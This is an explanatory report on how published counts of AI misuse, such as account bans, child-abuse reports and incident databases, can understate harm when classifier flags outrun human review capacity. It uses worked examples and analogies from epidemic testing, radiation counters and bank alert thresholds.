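# Overloaded detection and underestimated rates of AI misuse

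## How harm from deployed AI is found, counted and turned into a rate

Companies that offer AI models to the public watch for misuse, and several publish counts of what they find, such as accounts banned or reports of child sexual abuse material sent to the authorities. Volunteers and international bodies also collect cases of harm from AI in public databases. Regulators, journalists and researchers use these figures to judge how common such harm is and whether it is growing. Most of the figures depend on somebody noticing a case, and many also depend on a person checking it, but people can check only a limited number of cases a day.

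The number of confirmed misuse cases isn't enough to tell whether misuse has become rarer, because reviewers can only confirm so many. Suppose a company confirms 200 cases this year, the same number as last year, while use of its model has quadrupled. Confirmed cases per conversation have dropped by three quarters, which the company could present as progress. But it would get the same numbers if misuse had quadrupled along with use and its reviewers had already been working at their limit last year.

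### From harm event to statistic

A harm event is one act of misuse, or one harmful outcome, involving a deployed AI system, whether or not anyone notices it. (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses the term only for events that ended in real-world harm.) The first step in counting a harm event is a flag, which is a signal from a classifier, a user or an outside party that an item may be harmful and that someone should review it. A classifier is a model that sorts content into categories, here harmful and harmless. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several sources of flags for its chatbot Claude. Classifiers run alongside the conversation, each checking for a particular type of violation. Hash matching compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Users can also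 file reports.

Software does most of the detection at this stage, so staffing matters less than the threshold at which the classifier raises a flag. A low threshold catches more of the harm but also flags many more innocent conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 would have it. A test that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy would turn up 99 true cases and 9,999 false ones. Even a very good classifier can therefore produce more flags than reviewers can check.

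Flags that need human judgement wait in a backlog. Review capacity is the number of flags that people can examine in a given time, and saturation occurs when flags arrive faster than reviewers can examine them. The triage rule decides which flags reviewers see first, or at all. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic statement, says the company would "raise, prioritise, and queue human reviews" to audit its automated systems and settle edge cases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others go to "a small team" with the power to ban accounts.

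Much enforcement doesn't go through human reviewers. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026. That is about 63,000 a day, so software probably made most of the decisions. A shortage of reviewers lowers a count only when a person has to decide a case before it is counted.

When a person has to decide a case, money limits how many cases a company can review, and the material itself can too. Child sexual abuse images are illegal to possess in most countries, and viewing them in volume harms reviewers, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. A company therefore cannot send a backlog of these images to just any available contractor.

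A confirmed case may then go to an authority. Technology companies in the United States, for example, must by law report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, according to TechStory. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that runs the tip line, reviews the reports and sends them to the police, according to OpenAI's child safety report for early 2025. The same case therefore enters a second queue, where different staff have their own limit on how many reports they can review.

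The company has more discretion over threats of violence, and one case shows how serious the consequences can be. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what the company had known in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Its automated system detected the perpetrator's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and OpenAI banned the account after human review. The company saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral, and did not tell the police. It found a second account only after the perpetrator's name became public.

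The first account would therefore count as a ban but not as a police referral, and before the attack the second account would have counted as neither. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would refer the first account if it were discovered today. The number of referrals can therefore rise even if users' behavior stays the same.

Law and company policy limit the last step, publication. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their content moderation, but Anthropic's report under it covers only some features of Claude, for eight months of 2025. Reporting rules written specifically for AI are rarer. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted rules requiring companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, and the EU's had not yet taken effect.

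### Turning cases into rates

Suppose a service has one million conversations in a year, and 1,000 of them are harm events. Classifiers and users flag 600 of these, along with 900 harmless conversations, for a total of 1,500 flags. Reviewers have time to check only 500. If they choose at random and make no mistakes, they confirm about 200 harm events.

| Term | Definition | Value in the example |
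|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | harm events divided by use, including events nobody found | 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Observed harm rate | confirmed harm events divided by the same measure of use | 200 / 1,000,000 = 0.02% |
| Recall | fraction of harm events that the monitor flags | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |
| Reviewed share | fraction of flags that anyone examines | 500 / 1,500 = 33% |
| Hit rate | fraction of reviewed items that prove harmful | 200 / 500 = 40% |
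| Detected fraction | fraction of all harm events that ends up confirmed | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |

The observed rate is the true rate multiplied by the detected fraction. If reviewers choose cases at random and judge them correctly, the detected fraction is recall multiplied by the reviewed share. Here that is 60% of 33%, or about 20%, so about 80% of harm events go undetected.

If use then grows to four million conversations while the confirmed count stays at 200, the observed rate falls to 0.005%. The true rate could have fallen to 0.025% while the detected fraction stayed at 20%, or the true rate could have stayed at 0.1% while the detected fraction fell to 5%. In the second case, harm events have risen from 1,000 to 4,000.

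The company can count its flags, reviews and hits but not the 1,000 harm events, so it cannot calculate recall from its own queue. Measuring recall requires a set of items already established to be harmful, and companies rarely publish the results. OpenAI did so in November 2026 for a new classifier of child sexual abuse images. Rodriguez and colleagues report that its main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images in the test set tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test set resembles real uploads, any count built on this classifier understates abuse of Black children more than abuse of other children, even if reviewers have time to check every flag.

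The hit rate is easier to get and easier to misread. In OpenAI's evaluation on images that users had uploaded, the new classifier flagged 48% fewer images than the old one and found roughly the same number of abusive ones, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) relates. The hit rate about doubled while the amount of abuse stayed where it was, and somebody who watched only the number of flags would have seen the problem halve. (Epidemiologists know the hit rate as the test-positive rate.)

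### Enforcement counts, incident counts and prevalence estimates

An enforcement count measures a company's actions. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025, as reported that August (Anthropic, 2025), and 11.4 million in early 2026. The last figure is more than sixteen times the one from a year earlier, but this does not show that misuse rose by as much. The 2025 page refers to violations of the company's Usage Policy. The 2026 page also lists its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, so a ban may now have little to do with harm. Neither page gives the number of active accounts, which is needed to calculate a rate.

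Counts of reports to NCMEC are also hard to interpret. According to TechStory, OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026. Several reports can concern the same user or image, and the totals include follow-up reports. Detection methods also change. In 2025 Anthropic mentioned only hash matching, which finds images already on file. By 2026 it also attributed 2,018 of its reports to a classifier for new material, so some of the growth in its reports came from the added detection method.

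Enforcement counts nearly give a minimum for harm, but some of the actions they include are mistakes. Of the 398,000 appeals that banned users filed with Anthropic in early 2026, 42,000 succeeded. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 puts the precision of enforcement on Facebook at around 91%, which means roughly one action in eleven was wrong. A count can overstate harm when such errors and duplicates outnumber missed cases.

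An incident count is the number of separate cases in a database. The AI Incident Database filters submissions from the public, while the OECD's monitor searches news media. These collections can show that a type of harm occurs, and often how it came about. They cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how much AI use the recorded incidents came from, and the entries depend on what reporters and volunteers happen to notice. The count also depends heavily on whether it includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm. At that proportion, including near misses would make the total about five times as large.

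A prevalence estimate is a harm rate calculated from a random sample of all use, rather than from what classifiers or users flagged. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) describes how reviewers label a sample of content views as violating or not, and the violating share, with a margin of error, becomes the estimate for all views. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta estimated that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook. The company had previously favoured another measure, the share of removed content that its software had found before any user complained. That share had passed 97% for hate speech, but the company came to prefer prevalence because the older measure "doesn’t tell us what we are missing" (Facebook, 2021).

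The sample is drawn independently of the queue, so a backlog cannot bias it, but it may contain no cases of a rare harm. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot, clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations for risks that the safety system had missed. They found none, so the study could report only an upper limit on the rate, using the "rule of three". If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no case in *n* conversations is about e^(−*np*), which drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. Finding none in 600 therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/600, or 0.5%. In the example service, that limit would allow for up to 5,000 harm events, when there were actually 1,000.

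Some measurements also leave out parts of the service. Meta excludes private messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often the model misbehaves, but excluded business accounts, the coding tool Codex and all traffic through the API, the interface that software developers use. Such data would miss a scam operation run through the API.

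Some published rates only look like prevalence estimates. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. This is a share of all users, which a count of bans cannot provide. But OpenAI notes alongside the estimate that its detection system trades off false alarms against missed cases. If the estimate is based on that system's flags, it leaves out the cases the system misses. It also measures distress among users rather than harm that the model caused.

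### Overload and other reasons for undercounting

The idea that overload in particular hides harm comes from *An autonomous compartmental model for accelerating epidemics* (Budanur and Hof, 2021, revised 2022), which presents an epidemic model fitted to Austria's COVID-19 wave of autumn 2020. In the model, once contact tracing reaches capacity, a growing fraction of infections goes undetected, the epidemic speeds up, and standard models underestimate how fast it is spreading.

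Much harm goes uncounted for reasons unrelated to capacity. Sometimes nobody recognises it. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content, and even the clinicians it hired to judge its model's replies in mental-health conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Sometimes people who know about harm stay silent because they fear reprisal or have nowhere to report it; Wei and Heim note that not every developer has a reporting channel. Sometimes the definition of a reportable incident excludes the case. Several US states once exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

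These losses can stay a fixed share of harm events as use grows. A classifier that misses 40% of harm events will miss about 40% next year, provided that neither it nor the misuse changes. The observed rate is then too low, but it still rises and falls with the true one. Overload causes a larger share of harm events to be missed as more flags come in, so it distorts the trend as well as the level. More reviewers would clear a backlog, but they would not reveal harm to a victim who never complained.

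From outside a company, a shortage of reviewers can look like ordinary low recall. Wei and Heim warn against setting reporting thresholds so low that reports inundate the system. A company with too few reviewers can easily follow that advice by raising the threshold at which its classifier flags a conversation. This clears the backlog and returns the share of flagged conversations that get reviewed to 100%, but the harm events that would have waited for review now go unflagged.

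## What a review limit does to counts, rates and growth

How far overload distorts a published figure depends on how many flags arrive, how many of them people can read, and which ones they read. The arithmetic is simplest if reviewers pick flags at random and never misjudge one. (Most teams would rather read the worst flags first, and they then confirm more cases than random picking would give them.)

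### The capacity formula

Call the number of harm events in a month *H* and recall *s*, so that the monitor flags *sH* of them. Call the total number of flags *F*, false ones included, and the number that reviewers can examine in the month *K*. As long as *F* is no larger than *K*, reviewers read everything. Beyond that point they read *K* flags out of *F*. The reviewed share is therefore

*q* = min(1, *K*/*F*),

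and the number of confirmed cases is

*D* = *s* × *q* × *H*.

A hypothetical service has ten million conversations a month, of which 1,000 (one in 10,000) are harmful. Its monitor has 80% recall, so it flags 800 of the harmful conversations, along with 3,200 harmless ones. Reviewers can examine 4,000 flags a month, so they read every one. They confirm 800 cases, for an observed rate of 0.8 per 10,000 conversations. This is a little below the true rate of 1 per 10,000 because the monitor misses a fifth of the harmful conversations.

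If use quadruples to 40 million conversations and the harmful proportion stays the same, the monitor raises 16,000 flags. Reviewers still read 4,000 of them and again confirm 800 cases, so the confirmed rate is 0.2 per 10,000 conversations.

Suppose the true rate then doubles as well. The 8,000 harm events produce 6,400 true flags, while false flags stay at 12,800. Reviewers read about a fifth of these flags and confirm 1,333 cases, or 0.33 per 10,000.

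| | Starting month | Use × 4 | Use × 4, true rate × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million | 40 million |
| Harm events | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| True harm rate, per 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flags | 4,000 | 16,000 | 19,200 |
| Reviewed share | 100% | 25% | 21% |
| Confirmed cases | 800 | 800 | 1,333 |
| Observed harm rate, per 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 20% | 33% |
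| Detected fraction | 80% | 20% | 17% |

Harm per conversation had doubled, but a reader who compared the last column with the first would conclude that it had fallen by more than half.

When the true rate doubled, the confirmed count rose by only two thirds. Once reviewers are working at their limit, the confirmed count is *K* multiplied by the hit rate, which can't exceed 100%. The closer the hit rate is to 100%, the less a rise in the true rate adds to the count. A 10% rise in the true rate adds about 8% to the confirmed count at a hit rate of 20%, but only about 3% at a hit rate of 70%.

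A steady hit rate is not evidence that reviewers are keeping up. In the example, the hit rate was 20% before use quadrupled and 20% afterwards, when three quarters of the flags went unread. Growth in use multiplies true and false flags by the same factor, so a random sample of them contains the same mixture as before. The hit rate changes only when the true rate, recall or the false-flag rate changes. In epidemics, the share of tests that are positive does sometimes signal overload. *Course of the first month of the COVID 19 outbreak*, a study of New York State in March 2020, found that this share rose above 70%, possibly because testing was running out of capacity.

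The hit rate depends mostly on where the company sets its classifier's threshold, so a high rate doesn't prove that the reviewers have fallen behind either. The World Health Organization recommended a share of positive tests below 5% as one sign that a country had COVID-19 under control. In the starting month, the reviewers had a hit rate of 20%, yet they read every flag.

### What happens to growth

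Confirmed cases equal harm events multiplied by the detected fraction. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add (exactly so if growth means the change in the natural logarithm), which gives

observed growth = true growth + growth of the detected fraction.

If harm events grow by 10% a month while the detected fraction shrinks by 9%, the confirmed count stays flat. The same relationship holds for rates per conversation, because the true and confirmed counts are both divided by the same number of conversations. In the example, the true rate doubled while the detected fraction fell from 80% to 17%, or to about 0.21 of its old value. The confirmed rate therefore fell to about 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 of its old value, from 0.8 to 0.33.

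If the detected fraction is constant, its growth is zero and the last term drops out, so missing a fixed share of harm events lowers the measured level but doesn't change the trend. Epidemiologists rely heavily on this. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) gives a short proof for the early phase of an outbreak, when infections grow exponentially. Multiplying the curve by a constant doesn't change the slope of its logarithm. Because the slope is the same for every constant detected fraction, we can't use it to determine the true fraction.

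In *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*, Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) tested how changes in the fraction of cases detected affect estimates of the reproduction number (how many people each case infects). They simulated an outbreak in a population of one million, hid most of the cases, and estimated the reproduction number from the rest. The estimate for the start of the outbreak was right when one true case in ten was tested throughout, but too low when the detected share declined steadily. A sudden change in the rules on who could get a test temporarily threw off the running estimate by up to a factor of two.

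Reporting a constant fraction of cases can still bias estimates from methods that measure growth less directly. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) examines a model that infers reproduction from how strongly each period's cases depend on those of the period before. Randomly dropping cases weakens that link, so more of the new cases seem unrelated to earlier ones and the estimated reproduction rate is too low. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* describes a milder problem. With a constant fraction, the central estimate is sound, but the margins of error are too narrow because the usual methods assume that every infection was observed.

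The fraction may also vary. *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) disputes the idea that case counts are too low by a fixed multiple, and considers a scenario in which wider testing raises the share of infections that tests miss from 13% to 20%. If rushed hiring raised a review team's miss rate from 13% to 20%, the team would confirm 8% fewer of the true cases it read.

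When review is saturated, the confirmed count equals review capacity, *K*, times the hit rate, so its growth rate is the growth rate of capacity plus that of the hit rate. If the hit rate is steady, the published trend reflects only changes in staffing. *Benchmarking the Covid-19 pandemic across countries and states in the USA* (Asahi, Undurraga and Wagner, 2021) similarly splits growth in cases into growth in tests plus growth in the positive share. *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* rearranges this identity, subtracting the growth of testing from the growth of cases.

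Confirmed counts can also overstate growth. Doubling the number of reviewers in the second month of the example would double the confirmed count to 1,600 with no change in harm. Something similar happened in early 2020, when many countries were expanding their testing as the virus spread. *Assaying Large-scale Testing Models to Interpret COVID-19 Case Numbers* (Besserve, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2020) found that, across 66 countries, case counts adjusted for the number of tests predicted deaths better than case counts alone. In 13 countries before their first lockdowns, the unadjusted counts implied median growth of 0.20 a day, a doubling every three and a half days, while the adjusted counts implied 0.07, a doubling every ten days.

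If review is random, confirmed cases should rise in proportion to review capacity when reviewers are saturated, and should not change with capacity when reviewers have time to spare. Asahi and colleagues compared two weeks of April 2020 and found that 10% more COVID-19 testing went with about 9% more cases across 42 countries, but only about 2% more across US states. They attribute weak responses to extra tests going to healthier people, as expected when doctors test the sickest first. Random review is therefore probably too simple a model for the US states.

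Flat counts are the hardest to interpret. In *On the dynamics of the Coronavirus epidemic and the unreported cases*, Navas and Vergara-Hermosilla (2020) consider a country whose daily cases level off just below the most that its laboratories could detect. The epidemic may have stabilised, or it may still be growing undetected. They find the coincidence suspicious, since running out of tests does not stop an epidemic from growing, and they suggest adding a lot of tests to see whether cases jump. The same suspicion is reasonable when a company's confirmed misuse count levels off while use of its AI is still rising.

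### Delay and loss

Many systems keep flags that reviewers don't reach in the month they arrive, whereas the discussion so far has counted them as lost. Suppose 1,200 flags arrive each week and reviewers get through 1,000, oldest first. The backlog grows by 200 a week and reaches 2,000 after ten weeks, which is two weeks' work. All of these flags can still end up in the statistics. If arrivals then fell to 800 a week, reviewers would clear the backlog in another ten weeks and the final count would be complete.

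In the meantime, the figures mislead in different ways depending on how the company dates its cases. If it counts them by date of review, it reports 1,000 reviews a week throughout and the overload doesn't show. If it counts them by date of the event, the 10,000 reviews done by week ten cover everything that arrived in roughly the first eight weeks and nothing after that, so harm appears to fall to zero in the last two weeks. *Practical considerations* describes a milder form of this problem in epidemics, where reporting delays make recent infections look too few, and advises either adjusting for the delay or ending the series at the last date with complete reports.

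Longer delays are also hard to spot from the hit rate. In the simulations by Pitzer and colleagues, doubling the average time between infection and report biased the estimated reproduction number but left the share of positive tests roughly unchanged. They considered this perhaps the most difficult bias to detect, and they recommend recording the dates of symptom onset, testing and result. The equivalent for misuse would be the dates of the conversation, the flag and the review.

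If records expire, a long enough delay means that some flags are never reviewed. Say the company deletes conversations after four weeks, and each week 1,200 flags arrive and reviewers read 1,000. Flags that arrive in week 20 wait four weeks. From week 24 on, the backlog stays at 4,800, and about 200 flags a week, one in six, are deleted unread. A manager who watched only the size of the backlog might take its levelling off for good news.

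Under heavier overload, the difference between delay and loss hardly matters. After use quadruples in the monthly example, 12,000 flags a month go unread. After a year, the backlog is 144,000 flags, which would take the same reviewers three years to read while new flags kept coming in. Even if the company kept every record, most of those cases would never reach a published count.

### Gradual saturation and the dead time of counters

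Under the formula *q* = min(1, *K*/*F*), reviewers read every flag until the load reaches their limit, and only then start missing some. But flags arrive unevenly, so if unread flags lapse quickly, reviewers can miss cases on a busy night even in a month when they had enough hours overall.

Physicists have worked on this problem since the 1940s, because a radiation counter needs a moment to recover after each event and misses whatever arrives in that moment. They call it the dead time, *τ*. A reviewer who takes six minutes over a flag, while any flag that comes in meanwhile lapses, has a dead time of a tenth of an hour. Let *n* be the number of flags arriving per hour and *m* the number the reviewer reads. The reviewer is busy for a fraction *mτ* of the time and reads only what arrives in the rest, so *m* = *n*(1 − *mτ*), or

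*m* = *n*/(1 + *nτ*).

As the load grows, *m* approaches 1/*τ*, here ten an hour, but never reaches it. Physicists call such a counter nonparalyzable.

In a paralyzable counter, every arriving event restarts the dead time, including events that the counter fails to record. An event then registers only if nothing arrived during the *τ* before it. If arrivals are random, the chance of that is e^(−*nτ*), and

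*m* = *n*e^(−*nτ*).

Nistor, Heim and colleagues (2014) compare the two formulas in *Phenomenology of Rate-Related Nonlinear Effects in Nuclear Spectroscopy*. The formulas nearly agree at low rates but diverge at high ones, where the paralyzable reading falls. *Accuracy of the Water Vapour Content Measurements in the Atmosphere* (2010) finds the peak of the paralyzable reading by setting the slope to zero. The peak occurs at *n* = 1/*τ* and equals 1/(e*τ*), about 37% of the nonparalyzable ceiling. The numbers below assume a dead time of six minutes.

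| Flags arriving per hour | Read, sharp limit | Read, nonparalyzable | Read, paralyzable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 8.0 | 0.7 |

A team with a waiting list does better than the lone nonparalyzable reviewer because flags that arrive when the team is busy can wait, so its curve lies closer to the sharp limit. A team moves towards the paralyzable pattern if even unread flags take up its time. Suppose the reviewers in the monthly example have 400 hours between them, enough for 4,000 flags at six minutes each, and are then required to spend a minute sorting each incoming flag as well. With 16,000 flags, sorting takes 267 hours, and the remaining 133 are enough for 1,333 reviews. At a hit rate of 20%, they confirm 267 cases, a third of what they used to confirm, in a month with four times the harm.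 At 24,000 flags, sorting would take all 400 hours.

In *Statistical analysis and correction of the pile-up effect*, M'sihid, Parizot and colleagues (2025) shone an increasingly bright light on a detector of the kind used in Mini-EUSO, an ultraviolet telescope on the International Space Station. The average count rose, peaked and then fell, as the paralyzable formula predicts. The same count can therefore come from two different loads. A paralyzable reviewer who reads three flags an hour could be receiving five an hour or almost 18.

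Few devices are purely one type or the other. Patil (2010), in *Dead time and count loss determination for radiation detection systems*, adds a "paralysis factor" between 0 and 1 for how strongly missed events prolong the dead time, and found a value close to 1 for a germanium detector. Usman and Patil, in *Radiation Detector Deadtime and Pile up*, call both standard models "highly idealized" and complain that most people who use them give little thought to whether they fit. The fit is even more doubtful for a team of reviewers, who take breaks, get faster with practice and skip hard cases. The formulas are useful here for the shape of the curve, but it would be unwise to rely on results calculated from a team's figures.

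Dead time distorts trends as well as levels. *A new method of measuring the half-life of ¹⁰C* (2009) reports an experiment in which a counter recorded the decay of a radioactive form of carbon. The counter lost up to 5% of events at first, when about 10,000 arrived each second, and a smaller share as the source faded. Without a correction, the carbon would have seemed to decay more slowly than it did.

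For a nonparalyzable counter, the true rate can be estimated by solving the formula for *n*, which gives *n* = *m*/(1 − *mτ*). This works well at low loads but becomes unreliable near the ceiling, where the denominator approaches zero. With a ceiling of ten an hour, a reading of 9 implies 90 arrivals and a reading of 9.5 implies 190. The estimate also depends on an accurate dead time. Nistor and colleagues show that an error in *τ* shifts the estimate by that error times the square of the true rate. Misjudging the time per flag by 18 seconds moves the estimate by about half a flag an hour when ten are arriving, and by about 40 when 90 are. For paralyzable counters, the error given by M'sihid and colleagues' formula grows without limit as the recorded rate approaches its peak.

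A corrected count can also look more precise than it is. *Everything SAXS* (2013), a guide to measuring how materials scatter X-rays, says the uncertainty must be calculated from the events the detector recorded, not from the corrected total. If 100 recorded events become 1,000 after correction, the random error is still about 10%, not the 3% it would be if the detector had recorded 1,000.

A company is usually better off than the physicist, because its software counts the flags that nobody reads. If it knows that reviewers read a random 25% of flags and confirmed 800 cases, it can multiply by four to get a stable estimate of 3,200 flagged harm events. Outsiders generally can't do this. If they know only that reviewers examined 4,000 flags, the total raised could be 4,000 or any larger number.

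### Which figures fall, rise or stay put

Overload pushes some figures up. Asahi and colleagues found that across countries, 10% more testing was associated with a case fatality rate (deaths divided by confirmed cases) about 9% lower. Deaths are detected more reliably than mild infections, so the disease looks deadlier where tests are scarce. Figures on AI misuse could be distorted in the same way. Suppose one harm event in 100 has an outcome so serious that it becomes known whether or not a reviewer sees the flag. In the starting month of the example, there would be ten such outcomes and 800 confirmed cases, or 1.25%. After use quadruples, there would be 40 such outcomes but still 800 confirmed cases, or 5%. Misuse would seem to have become rarer and four times as dangerous, though neither its rate nor its severity had changed.

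The ratio of true to false flags among those reviewed is more dependable. When the true rate doubled, this ratio also doubled, from 1:4 to 1:2, while the hit rate rose only from 20% to 33%. Besserve and colleagues likewise found that the share of tests that were positive was a better guide to the epidemic than the number of cases, although it also became misleading once countries tested so widely that they reached people with little risk of infection. The ratio of true to false flags tracks the true rate only while recall and the false-flag rate stay the same, and a new classifier usually changes both.

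The table assumes that flags exceed review capacity throughout, that reviewers choose flags at random, and that the classifier stays the same.

| Figure | Use grows, true rate constant | True rate rises, use constant | Review capacity grows, nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | stays put | rises | stays put |
| Confirmed cases | stay put | rise, but by less than the true rate | rise |
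| Observed harm rate | falls | rises, but by less than the true rate | rises |
| Reviewed share | falls | falls | rises |
| Hit rate | stays put | rises, but by less than the true rate | stays put |
| True flags per false flag, among those reviewed | stay put | rise in step with the true rate | stay put |
| Flags per conversation | stay put | rise, but by less than the true rate | stay put |
| Serious known outcomes per confirmed case | rise | rise | fall |
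| Prevalence estimate from a random sample of all use | stays put | rises in step with the true rate | stays put |

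## How choosing which reports to review changes the estimate

Scaling up the confirmed count to account for unread flags works only if reviewers choose flags at random, and few review teams do. Some raise the classifier's threshold until there are few enough flags to review in a working day, and others start with the flags that look worst. Either way, the flags they read are not representative of the rest.

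### Thresholds set to fit the staff

A classifier typically gives every conversation a score, and the company flags those above a threshold. Suppose that harmless conversations score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and that each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and that reviewers can read 1,000 flags a month. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) also uses two overlapping bell curves and a cut-off, to describe how banks decide which transactions to report as suspicious.

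With *B* harmless and *H* harmful conversations, the threshold *t* that produces exactly 1,000 flags solves

*B*(1 − Φ(*t*)) + *H*(1 − Φ(*t* − 3)) = 1,000,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Recall is then 1 − Φ(*t* − 3). As use grows, the company has to raise *t* to keep the number of flags at 1,000.

| Conversations a month | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
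|---|---|---|---|
| Harm events | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Threshold | 3.10 | 3.78 | 4.50 |
| Flags, all of them reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 46% | 22% | 7% |
| Confirmed cases | 46 | 218 | 665 |
| Observed harm rate, per 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Hit rate | 5% | 22% | 66% |
| Hit rate just below the threshold | 1% | 9% | 45% |

When use grows from one million to ten million conversations, harm rises tenfold but confirmed cases rise less than fivefold. The observed rate falls by more than half, although the true rate stays the same.

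This isn't visible in the queue, because the reviewed share stays at 100%. The hit rate more than quadruples, and a manager might think the classifier has improved.

Raising the threshold is still sensible, because reviewers find 218 cases instead of 46. With the old threshold, ten million conversations would have produced about 10,000 flags, 459 of them true, and reviewers who read 1,000 at random would have confirmed only 46. But they could have multiplied that by ten to get a fair estimate of the 459. They can't scale up the 218 in the same way, because they don't know what share of the true cases they found.

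To learn what a threshold misses, someone has to read a sample of conversations that scored just below it. The last row of the table gives the share of that sample that would be harmful. It is 1% at the lowest load, where lowering the threshold would add mostly false alarms, and 45% at the highest.

U.S. Bank, a large American bank, ran tests of this kind for five years and then stopped. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank set its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, and capped the number of alerts from the six queries that produced the most. It employed 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period. An employee wrote in internal notes that the number of alerts worked was increasingly "based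 solely on staffing levels".

From 2007 the bank's staff also investigated samples of transactions from just below the alert thresholds. In November 2011 they concluded that, over the previous year, an average of 50% of the transactions in these samples had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. The bank ended the tests in April 2012 and kept the caps until 2014. When it later reviewed part of the period, mostly six-month stretches of 2013 and 2014, it filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity. FinCEN announced a penalty of $185 million, which also covered other failings.

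The 50% shows that the bank's cut-off excluded some of the material its own investigators thought worth reporting. It is not quite a hit rate as the term is used here, because a suspicious activity report is not proof of a crime.

Besides the caps, another rule prevented an account that had set off an alert from setting off another for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became. According to FinCEN, a limited review of three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts. An AI company that stopped flagging an account for some weeks after each review would miss repeat misuse in the same way, and it would undercount misuse most for the users who caused the most harm.

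### Reading the worst flags first

Other teams keep their threshold and let the queue grow, but sort it by severity. Suppose reviewers can again read 1,000 flags a month. A quarter of the flags look severe, and half of those prove harmful. The rest look mild, and a fifth of those prove harmful.

| | Starting month | Flags × 2 | Flags × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-looking flags | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
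| Mild-looking flags | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Harm events among all flags | 550 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| Confirmed severe cases | 250 | 500 | 500 |
| Confirmed mild cases | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All confirmed cases | 350 | 500 | 500 |
| Reviewed share | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Confirmed cases divided by reviewed share | 700 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Once there are enough severe-looking flags to take up all of the month's reviews, the confirmed count stops rising at 500. Reviewers also stop confirming any mild harm, even though it has doubled. If a severe case counts as 10 and a mild one as 1, the average severity of confirmed cases rises from 7.4 to 10, while the average among all flagged harm events stays at 5.1. A reader of the published figures could conclude that misuse had levelled off and become more severe.

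In this example, dividing by the reviewed share makes the estimate worse, because it assumes that unread flags are harmful as often as read ones. If *F* is the number of flags, *h* the fraction of all flags that are harmful and *h*ᵣ the fraction among those that reviewers read, then there are *Fh* flagged harm events. The division gives *Fh*ᵣ, which is *h*ᵣ/*h* times the true number. After flags have doubled, *h*ᵣ is 50% and *h* is 27.5%, so the "corrected" figure of 2,000 is about 1.8 times the true 1,100.

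The estimate can also be too low. Severe-looking flags may well be false alarms more often than mild ones, since novelists and people making dark jokes also write about bombs. If only 10% of severe-looking flags were harmful and the mild ones stayed at 20%, the same division would give an estimate of 400 harmful flags when there were actually 700. An outsider who knows the share of flags reviewed but not the sorting rule can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

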